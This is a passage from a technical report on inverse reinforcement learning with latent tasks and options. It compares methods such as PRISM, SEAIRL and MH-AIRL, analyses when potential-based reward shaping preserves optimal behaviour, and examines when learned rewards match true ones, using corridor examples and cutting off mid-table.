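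One remedy is to apply EM to individual steps. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) assume that intentions follow a Markov chain, so the next intention depends only on the current one. One reason they give for avoiding simple Dirichlet-process priors here is that these do not represent an intention's tendency to persist. Models with such priors often create redundant intentions and switch rapidly between them.

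A Markov chain can make an intention persist, but it cannot remember how often an animal has already drunk or how many times it has failed. Sheng and colleagues therefore replaced the chain with a recurrent network, which keeps a summary of the trajectory so far. In their method, PRISM, the probability of intention k at a given step is

P(k) ∝ g_k(history) · π_k(a|s)

where g_k is the network's weight for intention k. The E-step uses these probabilities, and the M-step updates the network and solves for each reward separately.

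In a simulated test, an agent became more likely to abandon its goal each time it hit a barrier. PRISM predicted the agent's behaviour slightly better than the Markov-chain method did. It also recovered the values of states more accurately when the agent was giving up, with an average error of 5.60 compared with 6.12. But for the original goal, a method with only one reward had the lowest error, at 2.06 compared with PRISM's 2.40.

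In recordings of mice in a maze, PRISM distinguished between searching for water, returning home and exploring. Its average log-likelihood on held-out data was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for an earlier method that uses a fixed window of history. These values correspond to typical probabilities of 52% and 48% for the mouse's actual move.

These likelihoods may be too favourable to PRISM, because its network takes the current action as input when it weights the intentions meant to explain that action. If the test uses the same weights, a model with one intention for each action could score perfectly without learning anything about goals. This might also explain why the likelihood on a large set of robot recordings kept rising from two intentions to six. Sheng and colleagues chose four for that dataset because the segments were easy to name: approach or depart, grasp, carry and idle. With five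 or more, the segments became very short and hard to interpret.

PRISM also needs a finite list of states. For the robot recordings, Sheng and colleagues grouped the camera images into 2,048 states and the arm movements into 32 actions, which loses the precision needed for fine control.

### Options and directed information

The adversarial methods for changing intentions build on *options*, which are reusable pieces of behaviour such as "fetch the parcel". An option has three parts:

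- the set of states in which it can start;
- a policy that chooses actions while it is active;
- a termination function β(s), which gives the probability that it ends in state s.

A high-level policy chooses a new option whenever the current one ends. In the corridor, the option "fetch" steps left and ends in cell −3. The high-level policy then chooses "deliver", which steps right.

Learning exactly where each option starts and ends is awkward. The *one-step* version therefore allows every option in every state and makes a choice at each step. If c⁻ is the previous option and c the next one, the choice has the probability

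π(c|s,c⁻) = β(s) · π_high(c|s) + (1 − β(s)) · [c = c⁻]

where β belongs to c⁻ and the square bracket is 1 if the option stays the same and 0 otherwise. In practice, a single network learns the whole expression and usually continues with an option that still suits the state.

*OptionGAN* (Henderson, Chang and colleagues, 2017) was an early method for learning options and their rewards together by adversarial training. It divides the state space and learns a separate reward and policy for each part. That would not solve the parcel problem, because the robot needs both options in cell 0. *oIRL* (2020) extended AIRL to options in order to learn disentangled rewards for each one.

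As with a task variable, a policy may simply ignore its options. Sharma, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Directed-Info GAIL*, discouraged this with *directed information*. Mutual information would allow the whole trajectory to reveal the option at step t, including events that happen later. Directed information uses only what has happened so far:

I(τ→c) = Σ [H(c_t | earlier options) − H(c_t | trajectory so far, earlier options)]

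H is entropy, the remaining uncertainty in nats. "So far" includes the action the option just produced. The sum measures how much the behaviour at each step reveals about the current option, beyond what the previous options revealed.

Suppose a robot switches between two options with probability 0.1 at every step, so the uncertainty about its next option is 0.325 nats. If each action identifies the option, this uncertainty falls to 0 and the step adds 0.325 nats to the directed information. A robot that chose its options by coin flip would add 0.693 nats per step. In the parcel task, the switch always happens at the same moment, so the contribution is zero even though the options are easy to recognise. Maximising directed information therefore favours recognisable options but also unpredictable switching, so the imitation objective has to keep the switches in sensible places.

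Computing the second entropy requires the true posterior over options, which is unknown. Jiayu Chen and colleagues, who are a different group from the developers of MSRD and FLAIR, derived a practical lower bound for their 2022 method, H-AIRL:

Σ (H(c_t | s, c_{t−1}) + E[log q(c_t | trajectory so far, earlier options)])

The first term is the entropy of the high-level policy, which is easy to compute. It is never higher than the original first term, because extra information about the trajectory cannot increase uncertainty on average. The second term replaces the true posterior with a trained network q, and any error in q lowers the bound further.

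Directed-Info GAIL leaves out the first term, so its bound can never exceed zero. Since directed information is never negative, the bound is almost uninformative. Directed-Info GAIL also trains the high-level policy by behavioural cloning and then freezes it while training the options, whereas H-AIRL trains both levels together.

### SEAIRL: a reward for each sub-task

*Learning Multi-Task Transferable Rewards via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yoo and Seo, 2022) makes the reward depend on a sub-task variable, c, that can change at each step. Its method, SEAIRL, first trains a network to infer c from the latest state, the previous action and the previous sub-task. The training resembles that of an autoencoder, since a policy must use c to reproduce the expert's action. The network then labels every step of the demonstrations and stays fixed during adversarial training. This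 simplifies training, but mistakes in the labels carry over to the reward.

The AIRL reward signal becomes

f = r(s,a,c) + γΦ(s′,c′) − Φ(s,c)

where c′ is the next sub-task. The reward r can depend on the action, unlike the state-only reward that Fu and colleagues recommend for transfer. The potential Φ has a specific meaning here, whereas in ordinary AIRL it can be any learned function h. Whether such a potential still leaves the best behaviour unchanged is less clear when c can change between steps.

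Φ represents *empowerment*, the largest amount of information that an agent's action can carry about the next state. In the middle of the corridor, the three actions lead to three different cells, so empowerment is log 3 = 1.10 nats. In cell 3, "right" and "stay" have the same result, so empowerment is log 2 = 0.69 nats. SEAIRL estimates empowerment with an *inverse model*, a network that predicts the action from the states before and after it. An extra loss ties the policy to this model and is meant to keep the policy from overfitting to the demonstrations.

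In theory, empowerment should not depend on the sub-task, because the same actions have the same effects whether the robot is fetching or delivering. The learned Φ can still vary with c, because the networks learn from the current policy's behavior in each sub-task and only approximate the maximum.

Yoo and Seo compared SEAIRL with GAIL, Directed-Info GAIL and EAIRL, a version of AIRL that uses empowerment but has no sub-tasks. In the Fetch task, a robot arm picks up a block and moves it to a target. MT10 is a set of ten robot tasks from Meta-World.

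| | Walker, average return | Fetch, success rate | MT10, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GAIL** | 7,128 | 46% | 14% |
| **Directed-Info GAIL** | 7,263 | 73% | 46% |
| **EAIRL** | 7,339 | 82% | 43% |
| **SEAIRL** | 7,213 | 97% | 82% |

SEAIRL brought no gain on Walker, where EAIRL did better without sub-tasks. On Hopper, another walking robot, all four methods scored within 1% of each other. This is likely because a walking robot's pose already shows which movement should come next, so the sub-task variable adds little. SEAIRL's large gains came on manipulation tasks with several distinct stages and varying object positions.

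In a transfer test with five pairs of robot tasks, SEAIRL learned from demonstrations of one task in each pair and then adapted to the other. It succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 72% for the best baseline. Yoo and Seo show that the policy reused its sub-tasks in a different order. These results are good evidence that the sub-tasks are useful, but success rates cannot separate the reward's contribution to the gain from the policy's. The baselines did not include PEMIRL or any other method with a task-conditioned reward.

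### MH-AIRL: a task code and options together

A kitchen robot may have to open the microwave, move the kettle and turn on a light in a different order for each task. It needs to know both the task and the current step. Chen and colleagues (2023) represent both in MH-AIRL, which adds a fixed task code m to the options c that H-AIRL uses for steps.

They fit options into AIRL by redefining what counts as a state and an action. The extended state is (s, c⁻), the ordinary state plus the previous option. The extended action is (c, a), the next option plus the ordinary action. The probability of an extended action is the product of the two levels of the policy:

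π(c,a | s,c⁻,m) = π_high(c | s,c⁻,m) · π_low(a | s,c,m)

This product replaces π(a|s) in the AIRL discriminator, and the reward signal becomes f(s,c⁻,c,a,m). The rest of the AIRL derivation still applies. In the parcel task, f can now reward a step left from cell 0 during "fetch" and a step right from the same cell during "deliver".

The demonstrations contain neither task codes nor options, so training uses an approximate form of EM:

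1. For each demonstration, sample a task code from q(m|τ) and then a sequence of options from a second inference network. This is the E-step.
2. Draw task codes from a known prior and run the policy with them.
3. Train the discriminator to separate the completed demonstrations from the policy's runs.
4. Train both inference networks to recover the codes and options from the policy's runs, where the correct answers are known.
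5. Improve both levels of the policy on the discriminator's scores and two information terms, then repeat.

MH-AIRL uses two information terms to train the policy, but not the reward. The first is the directed-information bound above, with m as an extra input. The second is PEMIRL's mutual-information term, E[log q(m|τ)], plus the constant H(m). This avoids PEMIRL's unstable gradient, but only the discriminator's loss encourages f to depend on the task. The known prior also keeps the task codes varied, as in InfoGAN.

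Chen and colleagues designed four benchmarks with several stages:

- a Half-Cheetah had to reach half its target speed, stop, and then reach the full speed;
- a Walker had to reach a speed of 2, stop, and reach a speed of 4, with a different body mass in each task;
- an Ant had to walk to a goal by way of a corner point;
- a kitchen robot had to complete four of seven jobs in a given order, with 24 different orders.

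The table shows the average true reward that the final policies collected on test tasks.

| | Half-Cheetah | Walker | Ant | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert** | 376.6 | 400.0 | 1,593.2 | 400.0 |
| **MH-AIRL** | 292.8 | 357.6 | 1,530.8 | 352.6 |
| **GAIL in place of AIRL** | 211.3 | 268.9 | 1,064.8 | 212.1 |
| **No task code (H-AIRL)** | 126.9 | 225.5 | 533.8 | 84.0 |
| **Option-GAIL** | −44.9 | 132.0 | 383.1 | 204.7 |
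| **Directed-Info GAIL** | 56.8 | 225.2 | 328.1 | 131.8 |

Removing the task code lowered scores the most on every benchmark. One would expect this in the kitchen, where a robot that is not given the required order can only learn an average of the 24 tasks. Replacing AIRL with GAIL also lowered every score. Without the task code, however, AIRL did not always do better than GAIL. In the kitchen, H-AIRL scored well below Option-GAIL, an earlier method that matches the expert's options, states and actions without an information term.

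MH-AIRL also beat PEMIRL and SMILe on all four benchmarks, with larger margins for the Ant and the kitchen. Neither PEMIRL nor SMILe uses options, so the result supports using a step-level variable for long tasks. Because all the methods received each test task's context variable directly, the comparison did not test how well PEMIRL or MH-AIRL can infer a new task from a demonstration.

The options were reusable. In a simple navigation task, MH-AIRL discovered four, one for each direction of movement. Chen and colleagues then used them as a starting point for an agent in two new mazes, where it received a reward only for reaching the goal. It learned much faster than agents without these options. The method's drawback is its complexity, since it trains five networks at different rates. After careful tuning, the researchers settled on a ratio of 1:3:10 for the discriminator, the policy and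 the inference networks.

All of these scores measure policies, not recovered rewards. The maze experiment transferred low-level policies and used a hand-written reward, and the benchmarks evaluated the policies trained alongside f. MH-AIRL's f has no separate shaping term, and it scores choices of options as well as actions. A new policy could therefore use f only with the same set of options, even if the expert's goal did not depend on those options.

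## Does shaping still leave the best behaviour unchanged once the reward depends on a latent variable?

AIRL can discard its potential h after training because a true shaping term never changes which behaviour is best. This also holds for a reward that depends on a task variable m, provided that m stays the same for the whole run. If the variable can change during a run, it holds only when the potential of each new state uses the variable's new value. Some published methods don't meet these conditions, and others have no separate shaping term. The theorems below come from research on reward shaping. The verdicts on individual methods are this report's own, based on applying those theorems to the published formulas.

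### The theorem and its proof

As Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999, adding the shaping term

F(s,s′) = γh(s′) − h(s)

leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever function of the state h is. The theorem also has a converse, which Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, restates. If F has to preserve the optimal policies without any assumptions about the dynamics or the task reward, it must have this form, apart from rescaling the reward or adding a constant to it.

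The proof writes out the discounted sum of F over a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

[γh(s₁) − h(s₀)] + γ[γh(s₂) − h(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γh(s_T) − h(s_{T−1})] = γ^T h(s_T) − h(s₀)

The term for every state between the first and the last appears twice, with a plus sign when the robot arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, so the two cancel. If the run never ends and h is bounded, γ^T h(s_T) shrinks to zero and only −h(s₀) remains. The policy does not choose its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's total by the same amount and the policies' ranking stays the same.

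In the corridor with h equal to the cell number and γ = 0.9, a robot that walks from cell 0 to cell 3 collects 0.9 + 0.72 + 0.567 = 2.187 in discounted shaping. Each later step in cell 3 adds 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3 before discounting. If the robot stays there forever, these steps add up to −2.187 after discounting, so the total shaping is 0, which equals −h(0).

The sum does not involve the dynamics, so the result still holds after a technician swaps the motor wires. It also holds for AIRL's objective of reward plus entropy, because the shaping adds the same constant for every policy and does not change the entropy.

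AIRL's h is a network that keeps changing during training, but *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) proves that a potential can change over time without altering the optimal policy, even if it never converges. The proof requires the learner to evaluate each state's potential at the time of the visit, so that the amount subtracted on departure equals the amount added on arrival. An AIRL implementation meets this condition if it scores each batch of runs with a single version of h. In most of the cases below, whether shaping preserves the optimal policy depends on the same condition.

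### What happens where a run stops

Training runs are finite, so the term γ^T h(s_T) does not vanish. With γ = 0.99 and 100 steps, 37% of the last state's potential remains. This can change the best policy, because the policy influences which state the run ends in.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a small counterexample. An agent chooses between two goals, each of which ends the run. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent starts from a state with zero potential, so the shaped rewards are 1,000γ for the first goal and 100 + 10γ for the second. The agent therefore prefers the first goal whenever γ is above about 0.1, even though that goal has no reward of its own.

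Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero at whichever state ends an episode, including when a time limit ends it. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. The fix also works for γ = 1, where the leftover term would otherwise not shrink. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) also uses a potential that is zero at an episode's last step.

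Nothing in AIRL's discriminator forces h to be zero at the end of a run. How much harm this does depends on what h has learned. Fu and colleagues show that under ideal conditions h becomes the optimal value function V\*, which gives the total reward an optimal robot can still expect from each state. If a time limit then cuts the run short, the leftover term γ^T V\*(s_T) equals the reward the robot would have received by continuing optimally, so it corrects for the cut rather than distorting the result.

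That holds only in the original environment. If a new wall separates the robot from a goal that used to be two steps away, the spot in front of the wall keeps its old, high potential, so a policy trained on f earns extra reward by finishing there. Setting the final state's potential to zero, or training on r alone, removes this incentive.

### A variable that stays fixed

PEMIRL's shaping term is γh(s′,m) − h(s,m). Once m is fixed, h(s,m) is an ordinary function of the state, so the theorem applies and the discounted sum of the shaping terms is γ^T h(s_T,m) − h(s₀,m). With the end of the run handled as above, f and r therefore have the same optimal policies for each value of m. The tasks don't need to share their dynamics, since the proof doesn't depend on them. The result therefore still holds when the task variable also sets a robot's body mass, as in one of the MH-AIRL benchmarks.

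The guarantee holds even when the inferred task is wrong. Suppose a demonstration goes right, but the inference model returns the value for "left". The new policy then trains on a reward for going left, with shaping that also favours left. Its best behaviour is the same as under r(s,left) alone, so the shaping adds no further error. If only h received the wrong value and r received the right one, the best policy would still go right, because the shaping terms would still cancel. They could slow training considerably, though, by favouring the wrong direction.

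The theorem does not justify comparing total shaped reward between tasks, because the remaining term −h(s₀,m) depends on m. If h(0,left) = 5 and h(0,right) = 0, two equally successful runs from cell 0, one for each task, differ by 5 in their total shaped reward. It would therefore be a mistake to assign each demonstration to the m that gives it the highest total f, or to use that total to judge which task the robot performs better.

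A robot that revised its estimate of the task while acting, which PEMIRL does not do, would need the result for changing variables.

### A variable that changes during the run

Take the robot that fetches a parcel from cell −3 and delivers it to cell 3, with a step-level variable c for the current sub-task. The pair (s,c) can serve as an enlarged state. Bahrpeyma treats potentials of this kind, such as one that depends on the current step of a plan or on the agent's beliefs, as ordinary fixed potentials over a larger state. The 1999 theorem then covers the shaping term

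γh(s′,c′) − h(s,c)

where c′ is the sub-task at the next step. Its sum is γ^T h(s_T,c_T) − h(s₀,c₀), and everything between cancels, including at the switches. The value of c′ used on arrival has to be the same one that serves as c at the next step. Drawing it afresh from an inference network would leave a random remainder.

It would be easy to write γh(s′,c) − h(s,c) instead. An engineer who reuses PEMIRL's two-part reward, which takes one value of m per step, and feeds it the current sub-task will get exactly this form. Arriving at s_{t+1} then adds a potential for the old sub-task, while leaving it subtracts a potential for the new one. Each switch leaves behind

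γ^(t+1) [h(s_{t+1},c_t) − h(s_{t+1},c_{t+1})]

The problem appears when the robot loops between two states, travelling from x to y under sub-task B and back to x under sub-task A. In this example, γ = 1 and every potential is 0 except h(y,B) = 5.

| | Same sub-task on both sides | New sub-task on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| **x to y under B, then switch to A** | h(y,B) − h(x,B) = 5 | h(y,A) − h(x,B) = 0 |
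| **y to x under A, then switch to B** | h(x,A) − h(y,A) = 0 | h(x,B) − h(y,A) = 0 |
| **One loop** | 5 | 0 |

With the first form, the robot earns 5 from the shaping alone every time it completes the loop. Discounting does not solve the problem. Let γ = 0.9 and suppose the real task gives a reward of 1 for every step spent in y. Starting from x, going to y and staying there earns a discounted total of 9, compared with 4.7 for looping. The faulty shaping term raises the total for staying to 13.5 and the total for looping to 28.4, so looping becomes the better choice.

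The error is more likely to matter with realistic potentials, because a useful potential for a sub-task peaks where that sub-task ends. In the parcel task, let h be minus the distance to the current target, again with γ = 1. When the robot reaches cell −3 and switches from "fetch" to "deliver", the faulty form leaves 0 − (−6) = 6 uncancelled. It leaves another 6 at cell 3 if the sub-task then returns to "fetch". A robot could therefore earn 6 per trip by shuttling between the ends of an empty corridor. With the correct form, a robot that starts in cell 0 under "fetch" gains at most 3 in total, however long it shuttles.

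Adding a bonus to h for each completed sub-task, which might seem to help training, could make r depend on that bonus, because the discriminator fits r and h together. Discarding h after training would then change which behaviour is best, even though r and h were separated so that h could be discarded safely.

### When the policy itself chooses the variable

The remaining term −h(s₀,c₀) leaves the best behaviour unchanged if an inference network sets the first sub-task, c₀. If a high-level policy chooses c₀, the term depends on that choice, so the shaping favours the first sub-task with the lowest potential.

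The training algorithm can extend this bias to later choices. Policy-gradient methods usually evaluate a choice by the rewards from that step onwards. Choosing option c_t in state s_t affects a positive shaping term in the previous step's reward and a negative one in the current step's reward. An algorithm that ignores earlier rewards counts only the negative term. In the loop example, choosing B in state y would appear to lower the return by 5, although the previous step's reward had already gone up by the same amount.

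Researchers have had related difficulties with shaping that depends on ordinary actions. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* describes a 2015 method by Harutyunyan and colleagues that converts any reward into a potential depending on state, action and time.

According to that 2025 paper, Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the conversion can change the optimal policy. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) notes that one such formulation keeps the first action of a run optimal, but not necessarily the later ones.

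For options, the bias disappears if the potential depends on the *previous* option c⁻, which is already settled when the policy makes its choice:

γh(s′,c) − h(s,c⁻)

The choice of c now affects only the current and later rewards. In the loop, this form adds 5 on the way to y and subtracts 5 on the way back. If the "previous option" at the first step is a fixed placeholder, the starting term no longer depends on a choice either.

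### Checking the published methods

The table shows what remains of each method's shaping term when summed over a run, excluding the potentials of the first and last states.

| | Shaping term | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| **PEMIRL, with an undiscounted total** | γh(s′,m) − h(s,m) | −(1−γ)h(s,m) for each state in between |
| **SEAIRL** | γΦ_old(s′,c′) − Φ(s,c) | The discounted difference Φ_old − Φ for each state in between |
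| **oIRL, as its formula is written** | γV(s′) − V(s) | Nothing |
| **H-AIRL and MH-AIRL** | None | Not applicable |

In PEMIRL, Yu and colleagues define the best policy by an undiscounted total reward over a finite run, but the shaping term in their implementation contains γ. Devlin and Kudenko state that the γ in the shaping term must equal the learner's own discount. When the shaping term is discounted but the total is not, arriving in a state adds γh(s,m) and leaving it subtracts h(s,m), so each visit lowers the total by (1−γ)h(s,m).

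This penalty does not become negligible as γ approaches 1, because values grow at the same time. Ignoring entropy, staying at the corridor's goal forever has value 1/(1−γ). If the learned h equals this value at the goal, the penalty is 1 per step, which exactly cancels the reward for being there.

With h = V\*, f measures how much worse an action is than the best one, so it is 0 for optimal actions and negative for all others. As long as the environment stays the same, adding up the values of f without a discount therefore still favours the optimal actions.

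The protection can fail when the environment changes. Let γ = 0.9, so that V\* is 10 in cell 3, 9 in cell 2 and about 5.3 in cell −3. Suppose a stiff door now blocks cell 3, and the robot has to push against it from cell 2 for 25 steps to open it. In a 30-step run from cell 2, f is −0.9 for each step of pushing, or −22.5 in total, and 0 for the remaining steps. Walking to cell −3 and waiting there gives a total of −20.3. A policy trained to maximise the undiscounted total of f would therefore walk away, even though opening the door is the only way to earn any true reward.

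Yu and colleagues' new policies did well in changed environments, so the mismatch cannot have made them fail there. Implementations of TRPO, the algorithm they used, commonly discount rewards, and the mismatch disappears if that discount equals the γ in f. To use an undiscounted total instead, one can set γ to 1 in the shaping term and the last potential to zero. Training on r alone also avoids the mismatch, because r doesn't include the shaping term.

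In SEAIRL, Yoo and Seo use the new sub-task c′ for the new state, which avoids the loop problem. But to stabilise training, they evaluate the new state with an older copy of the potential network, which they update only every few epochs. Suppose a state's potential has risen from 5 to 6 since the last update, and γ = 0.9. Arriving at the state then adds 4.5, but leaving it subtracts 5.4 when discounted to the same step, so each visit lowers the return by 0.9. This error is zero just after each update and shrinks as the potential settles. Bahrpeyma gives a form that allows the potential to change at every step. It evaluates the new state with the newer parameters, then subtracts that same value at the next step. After training, using one copy of the network for both states is enough.

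SEAIRL's policy also receives a bonus proportional to log Q(c), where Q is the inference network's probability for the current sub-task. This bonus is not a difference of potentials, so the theorem does not cover it. If Q assigns 0.9 to the current sub-task along one route and 0.5 along another, the bonus is higher on the first route by 0.59 times its weight at every step. The policy may then take a longer route because its sub-tasks are easier to recognise. The bonus is separate from f, so it can be left out when training a new policy. The same applies to the information terms in MH-AIRL.

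Even with these details corrected, Φ still could not absorb every kind of shaping. A separate loss trains it to represent empowerment, and the discriminator updates only r, so any other shaping signals in the experts' behaviour have to go into r. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees only that adding a potential leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

The formula in *oIRL* gives each option its own reward but uses one shared potential, the value of a state averaged over the options the policy might choose. Switching options does not change this potential, so the shaping terms cancel. But the paper also describes learning a value function "for each option". An implementation with a separate potential per option, and the same option in both shaping terms, would have the loop problem. The paper's transfer experiments would not reveal this error, because they ran the trained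 policy in the changed environment instead of training a new one on the reward.

Options also make constants in the reward more important. *oIRL* shows, under its assumptions, that each option's learned reward equals the true reward plus a constant, which may differ between options. Adding a constant doesn't change the best behaviour when the task variable is fixed and all runs have the same length. But a policy that can choose between options gets more learned reward by choosing those with larger constants, even if the true reward doesn't depend on the option.

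Chen and colleagues (2022) take all of f as the recovered reward, and their 2023 method, MH-AIRL, does the same with a task code added. Neither method has a potential h to discard, so any shaping that depends on the training environment's dynamics stays in the reward, as it does in Wang and colleagues' lane-change method.

MH-AIRL would be fairly easy to extend because it already treats the state and the previous option as one enlarged state. Its f could include γh(s′,c,m) − h(s,c⁻,m). Since the task code m is fixed for the episode and the potential depends on the previous option, these terms would cancel across time steps if the discounts match and the last potential is zero. The rest of f would also have to be independent of the action, or it could still absorb the shaping.

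## When does the learned reward match the true reward of each task?

The shaping theorem guarantees that f and r have the same best behaviour, but not that r matches the expert's true reward. If r rewards the wrong goal, f does too. For a single task, Fu and colleagues proved that AIRL recovers the true reward up to a constant under certain conditions. The result extends to each value of the task variable m, but each task then has its own unknown constant. The extension fails for tasks that look the same in the training environment.

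Recovering the reward up to a constant is a sensible standard because, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour explain in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a less precisely recovered reward could produce the wrong behaviour under some change of dynamics.

### AIRL's recovery theorem

The theorem has four conditions:

- the true reward r\* depends only on the state, and so does the learned r;
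- the dynamics are deterministic;
- the dynamics are *decomposable*, a condition explained below;
- training reaches its optimum, where f equals log π_E(a|s) for every state and action.

Then r equals r\* plus a constant, and h equals the optimal value function V\* plus a constant.

The proof is short. For a maximum-entropy expert, log π_E(a|s) = r\*(s) + γV\*(s′) − V\*(s). Setting this equal to f and collecting the terms for the current state gives

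[r(s) − h(s)] − [r\*(s) − V\*(s)] = γ[V\*(s′) − h(s′)]

The left side does not depend on s′, so V\* − h must have the same value in every state the robot can reach in one step from s. Two states are *linked* if a single state leads to both of them, or if a chain of such links connects them. The dynamics are decomposable if all states are linked. In that case V\* − h is constant across all states, and so is r − r\*.

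The corridor meets this condition. Cell 0 leads to cells −1, 0 and 1, so those three cells are linked. Cell 1 links cells 0, 1 and 2 in the same way, and the pattern continues to both ends of the corridor.

Now suppose the robot lives on a ring of six cells and has to move left or right at every step. Even cells lead only to odd cells and odd cells only to even ones, so no link joins the two groups. With γ = 0.9, both of these rewards then explain the same behaviour:

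| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True reward** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Altered reward** | 0.9 | −1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | −1 |

The altered reward adds 0.9 in every even cell and subtracts 1 in every odd cell. Discounting reduces the 1 to 0.9 one step later, so the changes cancel along any route. AIRL cannot distinguish the altered reward from the true one, because lowering h by 1 in the odd cells gives exactly the same f. But if the robot later gains a "stay" action, the altered reward makes it stop in an even cell, where it receives 0.9 per step, while the true reward would make it stop in cell 3.

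*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) found that Fu and colleagues stated their condition too loosely. An environment with only one action can satisfy it if chance alone decides the next state, because that action can link every state. But an agent with only one action reveals nothing about its reward. The paper's corrected version requires different actions to lead to the linked states. It also covers random dynamics, provided that each state has enough actions with sufficiently different outcomes. This shows that the expert's policy contains the information needed to identify the reward, but not that AIRL's discriminator can extract it when outcomes are random.

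Fu and colleagues tested AIRL on small random environments with 16 states, 4 actions and a reward in a single state. The state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant. A version whose reward could also depend on the action learned a shaped reward instead.

The fourth condition is hard to meet in practice because f must be correct even for actions the expert almost never takes. An action with probability 1 in 1,000 has a log-probability of −6.9, and one with probability 1 in 100,000 has a log-probability of −11.5. These values imply different rewards, but a set of 500 recorded steps will probably contain neither action.

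### Rewards that depend on actions

Energy costs and comfort depend on what the agent does as well as where it is. For such rewards, Cao and colleagues show that a single policy leaves one free number per state. Given any function v of the state, exactly one reward makes the observed policy optimal and has v as its value function:

r(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

In the corridor, a reward for every cell and action has 7 × 3 = 21 unknowns. The policy gives only 14 independent numbers, because the three action probabilities in each cell sum to 1. That leaves 7 unknowns, one for each cell. A state-only reward has only 7 unknowns, so the 14 numbers determine it up to a constant.

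*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to continuous states and actions. For a fixed starting distribution and fixed dynamics, behaviour determines the reward only up to shaping and changes in states the expert never visits. More data cannot remove this ambiguity. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore uses least squares to pick one representative from the equivalent rewards, and bounds the error in estimating it from a limited sample. The representative may still differ from the expert's own reward.

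It is not always obvious whether a task's reward depends only on the state. In Yu and colleagues' maze, the true reward combined the distance to the goal with a penalty for moving too fast. This reward is state-only if the state includes the speed, but not if the penalty applies to the robot's commands.

### Applying the theorem to each task

Once m is fixed, PEMIRL's reward signal r(s,m) + γh(s′,m) − h(s,m) has the same form as AIRL's. If the four conditions hold for that m, the same proof gives

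r(s,m) = r\*(s,m) + k(m)

where k(m) is a constant for the task. Yu and colleagues cite the single-task theorem but do not prove a version for several tasks. Such a version needs two more conditions.

**The policy has to match the experts within every task.** Matching the pooled demonstrations is not enough, since a model that ignores m can do that. PEMIRL's objective penalizes mismatch within each task, but averages it over tasks. Suppose the policy matches the experts perfectly in 99 of 100 equally common tasks, and in the last one the robot still goes each way half the time while the expert always goes right. The KL divergence for that task is 0.693 nats, but the average is only 0.007. The overall loss can therefore be low even when the learned reward for a rare task is completely wrong.

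**The demonstrations have to reveal the task.** If two tasks produce the same distribution of trajectories, no inference model can distinguish them, however much data it has.

### Two goals on one path

Two experts can behave identically even when their rewards differ. Suppose the robot can either wait in cell 0 or step onto a conveyor belt, which carries it through cells 1 and 2 to cell 3, where the run ends. Its actions have no effect on the belt. Cell 2 gives a reward of 1 in task A, and cell 3 gives a reward of 1.11 in task B. When the robot steps on, the discounted reward is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81 in task A and 0.9³ × 1.11 ≈ 0.81 in task B. Experts in both tasks therefore have the same incentive to use the belt, and even noisy experts would wait equally often.

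PEMIRL would assign both tasks the same distribution over m and so learn the same reward for them. This counts as success under Yu and colleagues' definition, because the learned reward has the same optimal policies as either true reward in the training environment. But if the belt is switched off and the robot can walk and stop anywhere, it should stop in cell 2 in task A and in cell 3 in task B, and a single learned reward cannot produce both results.

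Under decomposable dynamics, two ideal experts with identical policies in every state must have the same state-only reward up to a constant, so an exact tie between two rewards is a special case. The theorem does not apply here because cell 2 leads only to cell 3, so cell 3 is not linked to the rest of the corridor. A recording that stops too early can also fit two goals, but a longer one would distinguish them. On the belt, only a demonstration in a different environment could help.

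### A free constant for every task

The constants k(m) are independent of one another. Because m never changes during a run, no state leads to two different tasks, so the linking argument has no chain that connects one task to another.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) prove a more general result in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the state contains an *exogenous* variable, whose next value depends only on its current value and not on the agent, no number of experts can determine the reward up to a single constant. Exogenous variables include the weather and a stock market that the agent is too small to influence. A task variable that stays fixed is a simple example.

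This ambiguity is often harmless. Rolland and colleagues tested a grid in which a random wind, recorded in the state, pushed the agent. Experts from four environments with different wind patterns were not enough to identify the reward, and adding more experts did not help. Yet a policy trained on the recovered reward was optimal under a new wind pattern. Adding a constant to the reward for one wind direction does not change the optimal policy, because the agent cannot choose the wind. The same is true of a constant added to the reward for one task when a robot cannot choose its task.

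The constants matter when someone compares rewards across tasks. Suppose the learned reward for "left" is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, while the reward for "right" is 6 at the goal and 5 elsewhere. The higher numbers do not mean that right-going experts care more about their goal, since both rewards lead an agent to pursue its goal equally strongly.

Averaging the two rewards with fixed weights is safe, because the constants add up to one new constant. Taking the higher reward in each cell is unsafe, because in this example the reward for "right" would be higher everywhere. Mone and colleagues combined their elbow-up and elbow-down rewards this way, which makes sense only if the two constants are similar. Weights that change during a run are also unsafe, because the robot could earn more by moving to places where the weight on "right" is higher.

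### When a constant changes the behaviour

Even within one task, adding a constant to the reward is safe only if the robot cannot affect how long the run lasts. Suppose reaching cell 3 gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, while a pit in cell −1 ends the run with no reward. The robot starts in cell 0 and γ = 0.9. The table shows each plan's discounted total when the learned reward includes a constant.

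| Constant added per step | Go to the goal | Wait in cell 0 forever | Fall into the pit |
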